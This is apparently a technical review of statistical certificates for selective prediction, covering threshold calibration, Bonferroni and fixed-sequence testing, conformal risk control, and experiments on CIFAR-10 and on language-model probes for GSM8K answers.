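The proof also has a gap. It treats the 13 thresholds as fixed, but each step of the search depends on the errors found so far. Dividing by 13 is still enough if the candidates are fixed in advance and the true risk never rises as the threshold gets stricter. All the unsafe thresholds are then at the loose end, so the search can reach its first wrong approval along only one path, of at most 13 steps. If the true risk can go up and down, different calibration errors can lead the search to different unsafe thresholds, so a safe correction has to count every threshold the search could reach. With 5,000 of them, the minimum number of accepted images needed to certify a 1% target when no errors are observed rises from 943 to 1,535.

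### Five scores and up to 1,000 labels

*ShiftGuard* tests certificates when labels are scarce. Its author, Mitra Varun Gogulapati, trained one network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared five scores for it. The first is the largest softmax output. The second is the entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the classes. The third is the distance between the network's internal representation of an image and the average for the predicted class. Of the other two scores, one combines the first two and the other combines all three.

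Gogulapati used separate images to set 21 candidate thresholds for each of the five scores, and tried calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. This makes 5 × 21 × 3 = 315 rules, and one correction at 95% confidence covered them all. The next table gives the coverage on 10,000 test images for a 5% target, with the test error in brackets.

| Score | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
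| Softmax output | 70.8% (0.65%) | 80.4% (1.28%) | 84.8% (2.06%) |
| Entropy | 70.8% (0.65%) | 80.6% (1.30%) | 84.8% (2.05%) |
| Softmax and entropy | 70.8% (0.65%) | 80.6% (1.30%) | 84.8% (2.05%) |
| All three signals | no certificate | 67.7% (1.52%) | 80.6% (2.21%) |
| Distance | no certificate | no certificate | 62.0% (1.65%) |

The certified thresholds had error rates well below the target, as expected when the limit must hold for 315 rules at once. With 1,000 labels, the entropy threshold accepted 846 calibration images, and the classifier got 15 of them wrong (1.8%). The upper limit on the error rate, corrected for all 315 rules, was 4.0%. Planning to use only one score and one calibration set would reduce the correction to 21 rules. The minimum number of accepted images needed to certify a threshold, if none are errors, would then fall from 171 to 118.

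All five scores received certificates for a 10% error target at every budget, but this means little because the network was wrong on only 7.08% of the test images when it accepted all of them.

With 250 labels, the successful scores passed by a small margin. Each accepted 178 calibration images without an error, just above the minimum of 171, and a single error would have raised the upper limit from 4.8% to about 6.1%. If the true risk at this threshold was 0.65%, as on the test images, a new sample of 178 would be free of errors only about 31% of the time. The three-signal score had a test error of 1.59% at 70% coverage, so its chance of making no errors on 175 images was about 6%. The output-based scores therefore had a much better chance, but the contrast in the first column could easily not have appeared. The three output-based scores also rank images almost identically, so their success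 counts as one result.

The advantage of the output-based scores is clearer on the test set. The 5,000 highest-ranked images included 8 errors when ranked by entropy, 34 by the three-signal score and 48 by distance. However, the study covers one dataset and one network trained with one random seed, and the smaller calibration sets are subsets of the largest. It also provides little evidence about very low coverage, since every certificate covered more than 60% of the test images. At 5% coverage, 1,000 calibration images would provide about 50 accepted ones, fewer than the 59 that a 5% error target requires even for a single threshold.

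### Seven language models and 67 to 158 problems

Calibration sets are often this small when an expert has to grade each answer. Balaji reproduced this situation with seven open language models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that a program can grade. The models had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and answered 33% to 91% of the problems correctly. Scores trained on separate problems predicted whether a worked solution was correct, and a certificate accepted solutions that scored above a threshold.

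Each model had between 67 and 158 calibration problems, with one solution per problem so that the samples were independent. Balaji tried up to 20 thresholds at 90% confidence and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each combination of model and score, splitting the problems differently each time. The table covers the score that did best overall, a linear probe on the model's internal activations. The error rate is the share of all solutions that were wrong, and coverage counts as zero when there was no certificate.

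| Model | Calibration problems | Error rate | Certificate issued, target equal to error rate | Certificate issued, target ¾ of error rate | Mean coverage, target ¾ of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 158 | 64% | 96% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 154 | 16% | 93% | 62% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67 | 34% | 54% | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78 | 21% | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 22% | 31% | 6% | 3% |
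| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 10% | 39% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 9% | 5% | 0.5% | 0% |

The procedure often issued nothing even when the target equalled the model's error rate, a target that accepting every solution would meet. With Qwen3-8B, it needed 58 error-free solutions, or 78% of the calibration set, from a model that typically got about seven of the 74 wrong.

At the lower target, which is the useful one, the procedure issued a certificate in at most 10% of repetitions for 15 of the 21 combinations of seven models and three scores. Only two combinations reached a mean coverage of 10%. At a fixed target of 5%, mean coverage stayed below 1% for every model and score.

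A better formula for the upper limit wouldn't help much. Balaji tried two alternatives to the Clopper-Pearson limit, and neither gave higher coverage in any of the 21 combinations. The quality of the score mattered more. Across the seven models, coverage rose with the probe's AUROC but had no clear relation to the model's accuracy.

### When issued certificates are usually wrong

A certificate's guarantee counts every possible calibration set, including those that lead to no certificate. Such sets count as successes, because a classifier that accepts nothing makes no errors. The operator, however, only ever acts on a certificate that was issued. A failure, meaning a true risk above the target, can happen only if there is a certificate, so

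- P(failure, given a certificate) = P(failure) / P(certificate) ≤ δ / P(certificate)

If δ is 10% and a thousand teams each draw their own calibration set, the guarantee allows about 100 failures. When 950 teams get a certificate, at most about one in ten certificates is wrong, but when only 80 teams get one, all 80 can be wrong. Even a procedure that ignored the data, accepting every input one time in ten and none otherwise, would satisfy the guarantee.

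Real test sets are too small to show whether a given certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated scores with a known true risk. Correct and wrong solutions had normally distributed scores with different means, and each setting had 20,000 calibration draws.

| Error rate | AUROC | Calibration problems | Target as a share of error rate | Certificate issued | Failures among all draws | Failures among certificates |
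|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | ¾ | 55.8% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | ½ | 8.9% | 0.19% | 2.1% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | ¾ | 11.2% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | ½ | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | ¾ | 11.8% | 0.20% | 1.7% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | ½ | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | ¾ | 1.9% | 0.27% | 15% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | ½ | 2 of 20,000 | 0.01% | both |

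At most 0.3% of all draws failed, far below the allowed 10%. But where certificates were rare, half or more of them were wrong.

The fourth row, where the target is 8%, shows how this happens. The smallest candidate set that can be certified contains about 70 of the 154 solutions. Under the simulation's assumptions, a set of that size has a true risk of about 7.6%, so it is free of errors in only about 0.4% of draws. If the next candidate set, with about 77 solutions, is also free of errors, the procedure takes that one instead, and the certificate is wrong because the larger set's true risk is about 8.1%. Certificates in this setting come almost entirely from luck, and a set with a true risk just above the target is as likely to be certified as one just below it.

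When a certificate was wrong, the true risk was usually only slightly above the target. In the seven settings with enough failures to summarise, the median overshoot was 4% to 12% of the target, and the 90th percentile was 13% to 28%. For an 8% target, a 12% overshoot means a true risk of about 9%. In the last row, the true risks for the two wrong certificates were 54% and 63% above the target.

A user can't tell from a certificate alone how often the procedure would have issued one, so Balaji recommends reporting that probability next to coverage. Before labelling any calibration data, a developer can estimate it by simulating scores with roughly the expected error rate and AUROC. These estimates were off by about 10 percentage points on average when the target was three quarters of the error rate, but they ranked the 21 combinations fairly well.

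### Getting more from the same labels

The Bonferroni correction makes it harder to certify thresholds with a small calibration set, but developers can avoid most of this difficulty by using fixed-sequence testing. The developer chooses the thresholds and their order without using calibration data, tests each at the full failure probability δ, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure certifies the last threshold that passed. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if it approves the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ however many thresholds follow.

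The starting threshold matters a great deal because the strictest thresholds accept too few inputs to pass, and a sequence that starts there stops at once. With α = δ = 10%, a single threshold needs at least 22 accepted inputs to pass, even if none are errors. A sequence that starts at 22 inputs therefore stops if one is an error, whereas starting at 44 allows one error. Balaji used simulation to choose a starting point between one and four times the minimum.

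This raised mean coverage over the 21 combinations from 5% to 16% with a target of three quarters of the error rate, and the share of repetitions with a certificate from 10% to 28%. Every combination improved. Keeping the Bonferroni correction and cutting the candidates from 20 to 5 raised coverage only to 7%. In the simulations, the failure rate over all draws rose to as much as 5.5%, still within the allowed 10%. In the setting from the fourth row above, the method issued certificates in 12% of draws, up from 0.5%, and about 18% of those certificates were wrong, down from 52%.

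A bad starting point can still end the search immediately. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when language models should abstain, starts from several thresholds chosen in advance and divides δ among them. Each start then gets a larger share of δ than it would if δ were divided among all the thresholds.

One can also choose a threshold on half of the calibration data and test only that one on the other half. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves guarantees for this method and for the Bonferroni version. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) uses the split with α = δ = 10%, which requires 22 error-free cases, while a search over 20 thresholds requires 51. But the 22 must come from half of the labels, so with 150 labels the split needs a coverage of at least 29%, only slightly below the 34% needed for the search.

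Better methods still need data. In Balaji's simulations with a 16% error rate and a 12% target, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 needed about 200 problems to get a certificate in most draws, and about 500 to accept half of the solutions. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems weren't enough to accept half.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Such certificates hold with high probability, meaning that most calibration sets lead to a safe threshold. Conformal methods derive guarantees by treating a new input as one more draw like the calibration inputs. Much of the work on these methods gives a weaker guarantee, which limits the chance that an accepted input is wrong only on average over both the calibration set and the new input.

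An average risk can hide large differences between calibration sets. If half of all calibration sets lead to a true risk of 4% and half to 16%, at equal coverage, the average meets a 10% target, but half of the users have a threshold with a risk of 16%. The average may be enough for a service that recalibrates every day, but a hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for years depends on a single calibration set, so a high-probability guarantee suits it better.

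Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, compared average and high-probability methods on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted images. Over 100 resamplings, the plain average method accepted the most images, with an accuracy just under 90%. A version with a small safety margin had an accuracy slightly above 90%. Learn-then-Test, a high-probability method run at 90% confidence, accepted fewer images, and its results varied more.

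The average method needs the safety margin because a stricter threshold can raise selective risk as well as lower it, so the standard proof does not apply. Angelopoulos measures how much the result can change when one calibration input is left out, and calls the resulting allowance β. On ImageNet, a bootstrap estimate of β was 0.006, although there is no proof yet that the bootstrap estimate is reliable.

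The published bound on selective risk is α + β, but this leaves out the coverage. The underlying inequality limits the share of all inputs that are accepted and wrong to αc + β, where c is the chance of acceptance. Dividing by c gives

- selective risk ≤ α + β/c

With β = 0.006, the extra term is 1.2 percentage points at 50% coverage and 12 points at 5%. At 5% coverage, a 10% error target would therefore guarantee only that the error rate is at most 22%.

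Other conformal methods have similar limits. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that with G candidate settings and n calibration inputs, the average risk can exceed its target by an amount of order √(log G / n), so a fine grid needs a large calibration set. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives an average guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and recommends checking finite samples with repeated splits. *LEC* (2025) gives an average guarantee for finite samples, but abstains on every input if no threshold is feasible.

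*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives exact average guarantees for finite samples and distinguishes two quantities. The first is the expected share of all inputs that are accepted and wrong. A 1% limit on this share is weak at 2% coverage, because half of the accepted inputs could be wrong. The second is the average error rate among accepted inputs in a batch, which counts as zero if the system accepts nothing. This convention brings back the problem with rare certificates. If the average is at most 5% and the system accepts something in only one batch out of ten, the error rate in those batches can average 50%.

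Methods of this type also depend on the number of errors in the calibration set. Conformal selection, which Bai and Jin extend, compares each new input's score with the scores of wrong calibration cases. With n₀ wrong cases and a target α, its usual form accepts either nothing or at least a fraction 1/(α(n₀ + 1)) of the test inputs. With 25 calibration errors and a 10% target, that minimum is 38.5%. To accept as few as 5% at the same target, the method needs at least 199 calibration errors, or about 2,000 labels if the classifier is wrong 10% of the time. On Balaji's mathematics problems, with targets equal to each model's error rate, conformal selection accepted nothing in 74% of repetitions on average.

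Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, found hardly any difference between a method that limits the error rate on average and a version designed to limit it with high probability. Their system returns a set of possible labels for each accepted image, and an error is a set without the true label. On CIFAR-10, with 70% coverage and a 10% error target, both met the target, and the second version had an error rate of about 9.6%. However, the proof for the second version shows only that the coverage estimate holds with high probability, and its limit on the error rate is still an average over calibration sets.

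The close agreement also depends on the high coverage and on having about 10,000 calibration images. The second version multiplies the target by a cautious estimate of coverage, which is 1.4 percentage points below the measured coverage at 95% confidence. This lowers the effective target from 10% to 9.8% at 70% coverage, and to 7.3% at 5% coverage. With 1,000 calibration images the deduction is 4.3 points, and at 5% coverage the method can't meet its minimum requirement even if it makes no errors.

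### When new inputs differ from the calibration data

Every guarantee here assumes that future inputs resemble the calibration data. The binomial limits require independent draws from one population. Most of the conformal results need only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. The calibration labels can't confirm that either assumption will hold for future inputs.

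Balaji deliberately broke the assumption by applying thresholds certified on the mathematics problems to the same models' answers on other tests, such as science and common-sense questions. The target was each model's error rate on the mathematics problems. In 45 combinations of model, test and score, the model's overall error rate on the new test was above this target, and the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of them. In the 27 combinations with an easier test, the error rate among accepted answers never exceeded the target. Accepted answers were barely better than answers overall, with a median error rate of 94% of the rate for all answers on the new test.

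The way a system uses a score can also change the inputs. If a model writes 32 solutions to each problem and the system keeps the one with the highest score, the system tends to pick wrong solutions that happen to score well. For one model's probe, this selection raised the error rate among accepted solutions from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Fewer than 6% of all repetitions exceeded the target, but only because most had no certificate and accepted nothing. Calibrating on solutions chosen the same way restores the guarantee, but mean coverage then fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four main cases.
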